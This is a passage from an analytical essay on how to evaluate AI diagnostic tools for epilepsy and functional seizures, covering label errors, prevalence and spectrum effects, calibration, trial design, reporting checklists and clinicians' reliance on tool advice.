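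The experiment measures how often the doctors agreed with the labels. If 10% of the labels were wrong, that would be 30 of the 300, more than the residents' gain of 26 or the senior neurologists' gain of 23. EpiScreen was trained on labels made in the same way, so its advice could have moved doctors closer to the labels even where they were wrong. This is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because most labels are probably right and a tool trained on thousands of notes should give some useful advice. The developers could check how much of the gain was real by taking the cases in which doctors changed their answer and comparing both answers with a video-EEG diagnosis.

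### Does a shortened note still reveal the doctor's opinion?

A tool can repeat a doctor's diagnosis only if the notes contain some trace of it, so EpiScreen's developers tried to remove any trace by using only notes written before the diagnosis. But a doctor often forms an opinion well before recording a diagnosis, and that opinion affects what goes into the notes. A neurologist who suspects functional seizures may write "spells" instead of "seizures", ask about childhood trauma, and record that the patient's eyes were closed. One who suspects epilepsy may ask about febrile convulsions in infancy and order an MRI.

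Discharge summaries are a further problem because doctors write them knowing how the hospital stay ended. The Boston database includes these summaries among its notes. If the history from one were entered into EpiScreen, deleting the final diagnosis would not remove its influence on how the doctor wrote that history.

A patient's drug list also shows what earlier doctors thought, though less than one might expect. FSLS's developers report that 80% of people with functional seizures receive anti-seizure medication before the correct diagnosis, so a prescription for valproate doesn't distinguish them well from people with epilepsy. A note that a doctor has just stopped valproate and referred the patient to a psychologist would be much more informative.

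To find out which sentences EpiScreen relied on, its developers estimated how much each one changed the model's answer compared with having no information, and used another language model to sort the sentences into 11 categories. Descriptions of the seizures and their timing were often influential, as were the tests doctors had ordered and the patient's other illnesses. The developers take this as a sign that the model reasons much as neurologists do. That may be so, but test orders and psychiatric histories are also likely to reflect a doctor's suspicions.

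The EpiScreen paper also argues that the model learned something general about the two conditions, because it worked at a second hospital. This shows that the model learned more than one hospital's abbreviations or templates. But it may still have learned to recognise doctors' opinions, since neurologists in Boston and Minnesota have similar training and probably hint at their suspicions in similar ways.

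The senior neurologists scored 81.7% on the Boston notes. This is the best evidence that the notes did not openly reveal the diagnosis, because otherwise the neurologists would have noticed and scored far higher. Any remaining clues must have been subtle enough for experienced doctors to miss or ignore. No one ran the same experiment on the Minnesota notes, where EpiScreen's AUC was much higher.

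Ford and colleagues avoided this problem by using 41 transcripts that contained only patients' answers to recorded questions. Both the neurologists and GPT-4 had difficulty classifying these. EpiScreen's better results could come partly from doctors' opinions in the notes. But the notes also contain witness accounts and test results, and EpiScreen was trained on thousands of examples, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the opinions matter.

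Some software is designed only to find the doctor's opinion. *Automated epilepsy and seizure type phenotyping with pre-trained language models* (Chang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to extract patients' epilepsy and seizure types from notes, because diagnosis codes record these details poorly. It compared the models with epilepsy specialists who had read the same notes. If a note wrongly says that a patient has generalized epilepsy, "generalized" is still the correct answer for this kind of research, but a diagnostic tool that gave that answer would repeat the doctor's mistake.

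### Whether more records would solve the problem

One defence of labels from records is that a few mistakes hardly matter among thousands of cases, because random errors average out. This is partly true of training. Suppose that patients with a certain kind of note have a probability *p* of epilepsy, and that a share *e* of labels are wrong at random. The share of these notes labelled "epilepsy", which is what the model learns to predict, is

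*q* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

If *e* is 10%, then *q* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Whenever *p* is above 50%, so is *q*, so the model still picks the more likely diagnosis, but its probabilities are distorted. When it gives a 20% chance of epilepsy, the true chance is 12.5%. The woman from the supermarket has a treatment threshold of 20% when she is not pregnant, so a doctor who trusted the model's figure would start treating her at a true chance of 12.5%.

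Random label errors in the test data lower the measured accuracy of a good tool, however many records the developer adds. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a tool that is right about every patient scores about 90%, whether it is tested on 1,000 records or 100,000.

The bigger objection is that diagnostic errors are systematic. Frontal lobe seizures, for example, are especially easy to mistake for functional ones. Suppose 1,000 patients' notes describe brief, thrashing attacks during sleep, and 700 of the patients have epilepsy. Their doctors correctly diagnosed the other 300 with functional seizures but gave the same diagnosis to 420 of the 700, so only 280 notes have an epilepsy label. A model trained on these notes will learn that such patients have a 28% chance of epilepsy, when the true chance is 70%, and will classify their seizures as functional. With 100,000 similar notes, it would estimate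 the 28% more precisely and still give the wrong diagnosis.

### Whether careful chart review would solve it

Another defence is that specialists can read the charts and correct the labels. In the Vanderbilt review, reviewers who did not see the codes could find coding errors and separate settled diagnoses from unsettled ones, but they could not reach a clear diagnosis for 42% of the patients in the hospital-wide sample. Developers who leave such patients out make the test too easy, and those who label each of them "epilepsy" or "functional" are guessing.

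Chart review can correct a wrong diagnosis only if the record contains evidence that the first doctor lacked or overlooked, such as a later video-EEG recording. Otherwise the reviewer has to rely on the first doctor's account of the episode, as happened in the Northern Irish study that found only 2% of epilepsy diagnoses wrong.

Researchers can also base the label on what happened later. *Predicting seizure recurrence after an initial seizure-like episode from routine clinical notes* describes language models that predicted outcomes related to further seizures from notes at Boston Children's Hospital. The best model, which had additional training on the hospital's other notes, had an AUC of 0.897, compared with 0.725 for the best result from structured data at the same hospital, so the notes contained much information that the structured data lacked. A label based on later events depends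 less on the first doctor's opinion, but someone still has to decide whether the later episode was an epileptic seizure. If that person relies on the original diagnosis, any error in it carries over to the label.

Developers could train a tool on thousands of imperfect labels and test it on a few hundred patients whose diagnosis rests on a recorded typical episode or long follow-up. With 300 such patients, they could measure an accuracy of about 90% to within three or four percentage points.

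The test should include patients whose first diagnosis turned out to be wrong. Suppose 50 people had an epilepsy diagnosis for years before video-EEG showed only functional seizures. The developers could run EpiScreen on the notes from those earlier years. If it classified 40 of the patients as having functional seizures, it would have detected something in the notes that the doctors had missed. If it classified 45 as having epilepsy, it would mostly be repeating the doctors' mistake, and high accuracy on other records would not make it useful for finding misdiagnosed patients.

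## What a tool's measured accuracy means in a clinic

Even if every diagnosis used to test a tool is correct, the accuracy that developers measure applies only to patients like the ones they tested. A clinic may have a different case mix. Its prevalence, the share of the people tested who have epilepsy, may be higher or lower, and it may see other kinds of epilepsy or more people who have fainted. A change in prevalence alone alters the predictive values but not sensitivity and specificity, which change when the clinic sees different kinds of patients.

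### One tool at three prevalences

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% for epilepsy, and three clinics each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | 10% have epilepsy | 50% have epilepsy | 80% have epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy, flagged | 85 | 425 | 680 |
| Epilepsy, missed | 15 | 75 | 120 |
| No epilepsy, wrongly flagged | 45 | 25 | 10 |
| No epilepsy, not flagged | 855 | 475 | 190 |
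| Positive results that are wrong | 45 of 130 (35%) | 25 of 450 (6%) | 10 of 690 (1%) |
| Negative results that are wrong | 15 of 870 (2%) | 75 of 550 (14%) | 120 of 310 (39%) |

At 10% prevalence, about a third of positive results are wrong, while negative results are nearly always right. A clinic for people who have collapsed, most of whom fainted, might have this prevalence. At 80%, which might be the prevalence in a specialist epilepsy clinic, nearly two in five negative results are wrong, so these are the results that need checking.

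Overall accuracy is a poor guide to where the tool is useful. It is 94% in the first clinic, 90% in the second and 87% in the third. But in the first clinic, answering "no epilepsy" every time would be correct for 90% of patients, so the tool adds only four percentage points, compared with 40 in the second clinic.

### Why sensitivity and specificity change as well

A test's sensitivity and specificity can vary with study design and population. Introductory texts often treat them as fixed, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021) calls them "inherently stable", though it acknowledges this variation. For seizures, the variation matters more than the general stability, because "epilepsy" and "no epilepsy" each cover very different patients.

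Suppose the tool recognises some conditions better than others, and half of the people tested have epilepsy in both the developers' study and a clinic. The figures are invented.

| 1,000 patients | Share the tool gets right | Number in the study | Number in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy with convulsions | 95% | 375 | 125 |
| Epilepsy with only subtle seizures | 55% | 125 | 375 |
| Functional seizures | 98% | 400 | 100 |
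| Fainting | 83% | 100 | 400 |
| Sensitivity | | 85% | 65% |
| Specificity | | 95% | 86% |

The tool and the prevalence are the same in the study and the clinic, but sensitivity is 20 percentage points lower in the clinic and specificity is nine points lower. The share of positive results that are wrong rises from 6% in the study to 18% in the clinic, and the share of negative results that are wrong rises from 14% to 29%. A doctor who used the published sensitivity and specificity and adjusted only for prevalence would not expect these increases.

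Researchers call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain it in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* with a simulated disease that people have if a trait such as blood sugar is above a cut-off. The test measures the trait with some error, so most of the people it misclassifies are close to the cut-off. With 20% prevalence and many people near the cut-off, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. With the same prevalence but two well-separated groups of sick and healthy people, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%.

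Researchers get such separated groups when they recruit obvious cases from one place and obviously unaffected people from another. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% when researchers compare infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If one patient in ten has an infection, 78% of positive results would be correct based on the first pair of figures, and 50% based on the second.

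Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, examined 23 meta-analyses and found that sensitivity or specificity changed significantly with prevalence in eight of them. Specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher. Leeflang and colleagues attribute the link to other factors that change with prevalence, such as the kinds of patients. Referral is a likely example, because family doctors send on the patients they find puzzling. A specialist clinic therefore sees a higher proportion of people with the disease, but its patients without the disease are also harder to tell apart from those who have it.

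Some of the highest published accuracies come from data with hardly any difficult cases. Kahlon and colleagues describe a program that was 99.9% to 100% accurate at distinguishing seizure activity from EEG recorded between seizures, on two commonly used sets of recordings. *From Annotation to Prediction* reports 96.5% accuracy at identifying normal EEG activity. Its developers cut recordings from 28 people into one-second segments and discarded every segment that experts had not annotated. Because the 96.5% is a share of these selected seconds, it is weak evidence of how many patients the program would classify correctly from a whole recording.

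### NICE's warning about confirmed cases

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, reviewed 77 studies of diagnostic accuracy for its epilepsy guideline (*Evidence review*, 2022). Several compared people with confirmed epilepsy to people with another confirmed diagnosis, usually functional seizures, instead of recruiting consecutive patients with suspected epilepsy. NICE calls this a case-control approach and lowered its rating of the evidence from such studies because the people without epilepsy were more alike than they would be in practice.

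The warning is about specificity because people with functional seizures may produce more or fewer false positives than a mixed group of patients, and a study that includes nobody else cannot show which. In the invented example above, specificity would be 98% in a study limited to functional seizures and 86% in the clinic. Another tool could have higher specificity in the clinic, for instance if fainting were easier to recognise than functional seizures.

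The warning should cover sensitivity as well. NICE states that sensitivity is unaffected because it depends only on the people with epilepsy, but this assumes that the study included the same kinds of epilepsy as the clinic sees. Studies that admit only confirmed cases tend to miss people with rare seizures, normal recordings or frontal lobe seizures that don't show up on scalp EEG. Usher-Smith and colleagues show that sensitivity rises when the cases are more advanced or severe.

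NICE's committee wanted a test to exceed 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity before recommending it, with some leeway on specificity because it thought false positives were slightly less dangerous than false negatives. Even with 90% for both, half of all positive results are wrong when 10% of the people tested have the condition, and 31% of negative results are wrong when 80% have it. The committee considered one artificial intelligence tool, an app called Epifinder. Its accuracy looked good, but the confidence intervals were too wide for the committee to recommend it.

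An accurate test is also of little use if it works only where clinicians don't need it. In the reviewed studies, specialists could separate epileptic from functional seizures well by checking on hospital video whether the patient's eyes were open. NICE did not recommend the sign as a test by itself, because a hospital that can film a seizure can usually record the EEG at the same time. It did recommend early referral to a specialist. In one large study, the diagnoses that epilepsy specialists made from only the history and an examination closely matched those from video-EEG. A new tool therefore has to improve on care that includes such a specialist, or help patients who cannot see one.

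### What a two-way comparison leaves out

Suppose 1,000 people come to a clinic after a first collapse or strange episode. After two years, their doctors have concluded that 400 have only epilepsy, 100 have only functional seizures, 30 have both, and 370 fainted or had something else. They are still undecided about the other 100. A tool that can label a case "epileptic" or "functional" was 95% accurate in a study that compared those two conditions.

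| Patients | Number | What the tool can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy only or functional seizures only | 500 | 475 right, 25 wrong |
| Both conditions | 30 | Half of the diagnosis at best |
| Fainting or another condition | 370 | No correct answer available |
| Undecided | 100 | Nobody can score the answer |

The tool gives a complete and correct diagnosis to 475 of the 1,000 people. The study's 95% figure is accurate, but it applies to only half of them.

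Changing the tool's "functional" label to "not epileptic" would make it correct for someone who fainted, but only if the tool gave them that label. A tool trained without examples of faints has to classify a faint as whichever condition it resembles more, and a faint with jerking limbs may resemble epilepsy more. Only testing the tool on people who have fainted would show how it classifies them. Patients who have both epilepsy and functional seizures are harder to handle, because either label may stop the doctor from looking for the other condition.

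Undecided patients, who made up 13.6% of the Lebanese study, are the people about whom doctors are most likely to consult the tool.

### When a stated 70% means 70%

A tool that reports a probability can avoid forcing these patients into one of two diagnoses, but only if the probability is right. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, define calibration as the agreement between a model's estimates and observed outcomes. If a well-calibrated tool gives 100 people a 70% chance of epilepsy, about 70 of them have it.

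A high AUC does not ensure this, because the AUC depends only on how the tool ranks patients. Suppose two tools divide 300 people into the same three groups of 100.

| People in the group who have epilepsy | Chance stated by tool A | Chance stated by tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 40% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 70% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 95% |

Both tools rank the groups in the same order, so both have an AUC of 0.79. But a doctor with a treatment threshold of 20% would leave the first group untreated using tool A and treat it using tool B, even though 90 of its 100 people do not have epilepsy. A doctor needs accurate probabilities, but also needs the tool to tell patients apart, which it cannot do if it gives every patient the clinic's average chance of epilepsy, even though it would then be perfectly calibrated on average.

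Calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose a tool is well calibrated in a study where half of the people have epilepsy. In a clinic with a different prevalence, its probabilities need the following correction:

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of epilepsy in the clinic / odds of epilepsy in the study)

If a tool gives a 70% probability of epilepsy, the odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Half the patients in the study had epilepsy, so the odds before using the tool were 1. In a clinic with 10% prevalence, those odds are 1/9. Multiplying 2.33 by 1/9 gives corrected odds of 0.26, or a probability of about 21%. In a clinic with 80% prevalence, the same 70% should be about 90%. This correction works only if prevalence is the only difference between the study and the clinic. If the clinic also sees different kinds of epilepsy, someone has to check the tool's probabilities against the clinic's own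 patients.

Developers sometimes create the same distortion by training a model on equal numbers of each diagnosis when one is much rarer than the other, which makes the model overestimate how likely the rarer one is. Collins and colleagues ask developers to report whether they did this and how they corrected the probabilities afterwards.

Clinical tools can be well calibrated. *From Annotation to Prediction* describes 2HELPS2B, a score that combines five EEG patterns with any history of seizures to estimate the chance that a hospital patient on continuous EEG will have a seizure soon. Its estimates range from 5% to over 95%, and a later study at many hospitals confirmed its calibration. But predicting a seizure that the EEG will record within hours or days is easier to check than diagnosing epilepsy, because doctors soon learn whether the seizure occurred and seldom need the patient's history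 to tell.

### What an adequate study would include

An adequate test would enrol every patient who comes to the participating clinics with a suspected first seizure, before anyone has sorted them. The tool would get only the information available at that visit. The results would include people who turn out to have fainted, or to have both epilepsy and psychogenic non-epileptic seizures.

These patients need a diagnosis that does not depend on the tool or on the first doctor's impression. Monitoring can supply it for those with frequent episodes, but most of the others will need follow-up. Ménétré, Rayatdoost and colleagues, in *AI‐Augmented EEG interpretation*, show that using follow-up in this way is feasible. They trained a classifier on about ten minutes of resting EEG from people with a possible first seizure and took the diagnosis from a standardised two-year follow-up. The work is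 at an early stage, since they tested the classifier by cross-validation. Several of them also work for the company developing it. The classifier uses discharges that an expert has marked, so a clinic without an expert could not use it in that form.

The doctors who settle the diagnosis should not see the tool's answer. Lack of this blinding was one of the main reasons NICE rated most of its evidence as low or very low quality. Some patients will still have no firm diagnosis after two years. Researchers can show how much these patients could affect the measured accuracy by counting the tool as right about all of them and then wrong about all of them. If 50 of 1,000 diagnoses remain open and the tool is right about 855 of the other 950, its accuracy lies between 85.5% and 90.5%.

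Researchers should report every abstention, because accuracy among the answered cases alone can make a tool look better than it is, as it did for EpiScalp. They should also report abstentions separately for people with and without epilepsy. If a tool abstains mostly on patients with one diagnosis, an abstention hints at that diagnosis, which its designers did not intend.

Studies should report a tool's results separately by sex, age and psychiatric history because an average can hide a serious failure. Functional seizures are more often diagnosed in women and in people with psychiatric problems, so a tool may learn to underestimate the chance of epilepsy in those groups. Suppose it detects epilepsy in 90% of people without a psychiatric history and 60% of people with one. If a fifth of the people with epilepsy have such a history, its overall sensitivity is still 84%. Calibration can fail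 in the same way. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 men and 100 women a 70% chance of epilepsy, and 85 of the men and 55 of the women have it. The estimate matches the overall rate but is too low for the men and too high for the women.

Such comparisons require many patients. In this example, only 80 of 400 people with epilepsy would have a psychiatric history, and a sensitivity of 60% measured in those 80 would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

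### What only a randomised comparison can measure

A diagnostic tool can be accurate without benefiting patients, and NICE points out that an accuracy study cannot show how a test's accuracy affects their health. A correct answer does not help the patient if the doctor ignores it or would have reached the same diagnosis that day without it. NICE looked for randomised trials that had measured this effect and found only two. Both compared ways of recording an EEG in emergency patients with reduced consciousness, who differ from people coming to a clinic with a history that suggests epilepsy.

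A suitable trial would assign clinics at random to work with or without the tool. Assigning individual patients would be simpler, but doctors might apply what they learn from the tool to patients in the other group. Clinics without the tool should provide good ordinary care. In England, for example, NICE's *Diagnosis and assessment of epilepsy* suggests considering a sleep-deprived EEG when the routine one is normal, and up to 48 hours of portable recording if doubt remains.

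The trial should measure three outcomes together, because a tool could improve one while worsening another. The first is the time to correct diagnosis, from the first visit to the date doctors made the diagnosis that follow-up later confirmed. A tool that only encouraged doctors to decide sooner would not shorten this time. The second is needless medication, measured as the months that people without epilepsy spend on anti-seizure drugs prescribed for it. The third is missed epilepsy, measured as the share of people with epilepsy who have not been diagnosed with it after a year, along with the seizures they have in the meantime.

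The rate of missed epilepsy would probably determine the size of the trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of epilepsy cases missed from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 430 people with epilepsy in each group. If 40% of the people enrolled have epilepsy, the trial would need roughly 2,200 patients in total. It would need more if it assigned whole clinics to each group, since patients at one clinic tend to receive similar care.

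### What the reporting standards require

Medical researchers have agreed on checklists for reporting studies of artificial intelligence. Each covers a different kind of study, so reporting a tool's full testing would require several.

| Checklist | Kind of study | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Developing or evaluating a model that predicts a diagnosis or outcome | Calibration, missing data, results in key subgroups |
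| STARD-AI (2025) | Measuring diagnostic accuracy | Where the data came from, who annotated them, testing elsewhere |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small early studies in which the tool affects real care | Safety, how doctors use the tool, which version they used |
| CONSORT-AI | Clinical trials | The tool as the treatment under test |

The newest reporting guideline is STARD-AI, published in September 2025 (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). It extends STARD, an older checklist published by the EQUATOR Network, which promotes good reporting of health research. STARD already includes items on how researchers handled unclear results, how severe the disease was and which other conditions the patients without it had. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*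 (2026), the new items cover areas such as data origin, annotation, testing on outside data and fairness. If the EEG and video studies discussed earlier had followed all these items, readers could have seen at once how many patients got no answer and how many had fainted.

DECIDE-AI covers early clinical evaluation, a stage that most seizure tools have not reached. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) count both doctors and patients as study participants, because a tool's effect depends on who uses it. Doctors' trust in a tool changes as they gain experience, but the checklist omits trust because there is no accepted way to measure it.

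A study can follow any of these checklists and still be poor. Collins and colleagues say theirs is not a quality appraisal tool, and Vasey and colleagues warn against treating adherence as a sign of sound methods. A study of 30 people with obvious epilepsy and 30 with obvious functional seizures could report every item and still be of very little use to a clinic. The TRIPOD+AI item on subgroups gives social and demographic groups as its example, so researchers could satisfy it without reporting results by psychiatric history.

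QUADAS-C, a tool for assessing study quality, covers comparisons such as doctors' readings with and without software, the design that EpiScreen's developers used. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (2026) explains that reviewers use it to check whether researchers allocated the readings fairly and kept them independent. But it covers only bias, so reviewers have to check separately whether the patients resemble those in a clinic.

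### A trial under way, and whether trials are too slow

The German trial ALVEEG comes closest to the randomised comparison described above. *Study protocol for the health economic evaluation of outpatient long-term video EEGs* (Schulz, Münchenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to enrol 688 people at five epilepsy centres. Half have video-EEG at home, with software that analyses the recording for the neurologist, and half have the usual monitoring in hospital. The main outcome is the share of patients for whom the recording answers the clinical question, such as which diagnosis they have or how to treat them.

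The trial will show whether monitoring at home can replace a hospital stay, which could matter where beds are scarce. It will provide less evidence about the software, because the home group also gets a different setting, different equipment and a phone app, so researchers won't be able to attribute any difference in results to the software. The trial also counts a question as resolved when the recording determines a diagnosis, whether or not that diagnosis later proves right. The researchers expect to resolve 80% of questions in hospital and accept a relative difference of up to 15%, so home monitoring could resolve 12 percentage points fewer and still fall within the margin. They also exclude people with "additional psychosocial needs", which may remove some of those with functional seizures.

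*Personalised selection of medication for newly diagnosed adult epilepsy* (Thom, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes another trial, which randomises patients to test a personalised choice of drug. The trial begins after diagnosis, so it cannot show whether a tool would have prevented a misdiagnosis.

Researchers registered the ALVEEG trial in December 2023, and the last insurance data are due in March 2027. Developers can object that a tool will have changed several times by then, so the trial will evaluate a version nobody uses. The speed of change in AI is also a problem for the checklists, and *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* (2026) lists it among the limitations of STARD-AI. The objection is partly fair, but a two-year follow-up cannot be shortened, because researchers must wait for patients' next episodes.

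But researchers need to wait only once. If they store the EEGs, notes and videos from 1,000 consecutive first visits and follow the patients until their diagnoses settle, they can test every later version on the same material within days. An independent body would have to keep the collection private, since developers who tested against it repeatedly would start to fit their tools to it. Comparing two versions also takes little work, because only the patients whose answers changed can affect the difference in accuracy. If a new version changes its answer for 50 of the 1,000 patients, correcting 35 errors and introducing 15, its accuracy rises by two percentage points.

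A stored collection cannot show how doctors react to the tool, so it does not replace a trial. To limit the delay, Vasey and colleagues suggest letting developers revise a tool during small early studies, as long as they do so safely and report the changes, and then keeping one version unchanged for the large trial. Changes during a comparative trial are more controversial, and some researchers reject them entirely because the result becomes hard to interpret. One possible compromise is to write the changes into the protocol in advance. A trial could allow any update that does at least as well as the previous version on the patients in the stored collection, including in each subgroup. The trial would then test the use of a regularly updated tool, which is closer to what a clinic would buy.

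Updates do not always improve a tool, either. Vasey and colleagues note that even a small difference between the data a tool was trained on and the patients it is used on can change its performance considerably. If a hospital skipped testing because a tool changes every year, it would know even less about the version it was using.

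## When clinicians and patients should rely on a tool

A tool that did well in a trial will still be wrong about some patients, so the doctor using it has to decide when to follow it. Trust, reliance and trustworthiness are easy to confuse. Trust is the belief that a tool is usually right. Reliance is acting on the tool's answer, such as by changing a diagnosis to match it. A tool is trustworthy for a given kind of patient and decision if doctors would do well to follow it. A neurologist who distrusts EEG software may still sign its report at the end of a long clinic, and a resident may trust a program that nobody has tested on people who faint.

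Automation bias means following a tool against better evidence. Suppose software reports epileptiform discharges on the EEG of the woman who collapsed in the supermarket. If her neurologist recognises the waves as harmless wicket spikes but reports discharges anyway, that is automation bias. If the neurologist cannot tell whether the waves are harmless, and the software is known to be better at judging them, following it is reasonable even if the software turns out to be wrong.

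Whether reliance helps depends on how often the tool is right. Let *t* be the share of patients the tool is right about, *a* the doctor's accuracy when the tool is right, and *b* the doctor's accuracy when it is wrong:

accuracy with the tool = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b*

Suppose a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time. With a diagnostic tool, the doctor is right 95% of the time when the tool is right, but only 30% of the time when it is wrong. If the tool is right about 85% of patients, the doctor's accuracy rises to 85%. In a clinic with harder cases, where the tool is right about only 60% of patients, relying on it in the same way lowers the doctor's accuracy to 69%. With these figures, the tool helps only if it is right about more than 69% of patients.

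### How often doctors follow wrong advice

The closest parallel to software that reads EEGs is the machine that prints a diagnosis on a heart tracing. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study of tracings that machines had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10%.

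Experiments can produce much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%. The experiment shows that experience gives only partial protection. It doesn't show how large the effect is in practice, because real products are wrong less often and no patient's care depended on the answers.

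A tool can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag an abnormality. In a small study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers working unaided found a median of 71% of the cancers that a software tool had missed, but only 39% when they used the tool. An EEG reader might likewise look less carefully at a recording that software has labelled normal.

Doctors can also rely on a tool too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed good advice, but the trial did not test why they gained so little.

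### Do reasons help doctors catch mistakes?

The usual remedy is to have the tool show its reasons, on the theory that clinicians who see them can spot errors and so make better decisions. Papers on EEG software often put this in terms of trust, but more trust is an improvement only if the tool is reliable. *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management* warns that doctors have limited trust in models whose logic they cannot follow, and *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom*, which lists an EEG software company among its affiliations, says much the same.

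The argument first requires that the reasons a tool displays are the ones it used, and often they are not. Many explanation methods work out an approximate account after the model has answered, and Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory accounts of the same answer. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, avoided this problem by building the explanation into the model. Their program classifies a new EEG sample by how closely it resembles stored examples and shows the user those examples, so the explanation matches the calculation.

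Clinicians also have to recognise when a tool gives a bad reason for its answer. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure. According to Malcom and Smith's University of Michigan article on the study, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

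The researchers also deliberately biased some models. One tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help them recover it. This is strong evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard, but weaker evidence against explanations in words, since a clinician may not realise that a coloured patch over a bone means the model is using the patient's age.

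In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw written step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw an answer with little or no explanation.

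| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4 was right | Gave GPT-4's answer when it was right | Gave GPT-4's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 28% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help doctors to identify and correct errors. That is true when the reasons are compared with the ranked list, but radiologists were no better at rejecting wrong advice with the reasons than with the nearly bare answer (the published percentages imply 28 wrong answers out of 92 with reasons and 34 out of 120 without). The gain seems to come from radiologists accepting more of the correct answers, and from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its steps. In the cases where all three formats were equally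 right or wrong, the reasons had no significant effect, although an analysis of all the cases that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured them. The experiment used GPT-4, and newer models may give better explanations.

Barnett and colleagues ran the experiment closest to epilepsy care. Eight people who were not EEG experts, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, sorted 100 EEG samples from intensive care patients into six patterns, one of which was seizures. Each person did this once with the program and once without it, two weeks apart and in random order. Average accuracy was 47% without the program and 71% with it, and everyone did better with it.

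This is a large gain, but it may have come from the program's answers alone, because no reader used the program without its explanations. The test of EpiScreen with neurologists has the same limitation. Experts had also largely agreed on the samples, so the program probably made few mistakes for the readers to catch. Two readers gave the same answer 62% of the time with the program's help, compared with 47% without it. More agreement is welcome if the shared answer is right, but if all the readers follow one program, a second reader is less likely to catch the first one's mistake.

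One study that separated the effect of explanations from that of predictions found that explanations added little benefit. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a visual explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Easier tests can produce more favourable results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only correct advice, so it could not show whether explanations help people reject errors.

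Training clinicians to use AI does not reliably protect them from its errors either. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. About 70% chose to consult ChatGPT. Those whose version contained deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those whose version did not. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

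Explanations are probably most useful when a doctor can quickly check them against the original recording. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI has helped in mammography and colonoscopy partly because it points to a spot the doctor can inspect. EEG software could mark the second where it found a discharge, and video software could mark the moment the patient's eyes closed. A highlighted sentence in the notes is harder to check, because it may only show what an earlier doctor believed.

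### Before or after the doctor commits to a view

A tool can give its answer before or after the doctor forms an opinion. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnostic accuracy and late ones made little difference, presumably because doctors had already settled on a diagnosis. Sánchez instead recommends that doctors form hypotheses first, then treat the tool's answer as one more piece of evidence. That recommendation is part of a conceptual framework and has not been tested. An early answer can do more good when it is right and more harm when it is wrong, so the best order depends partly on the tool's accuracy.

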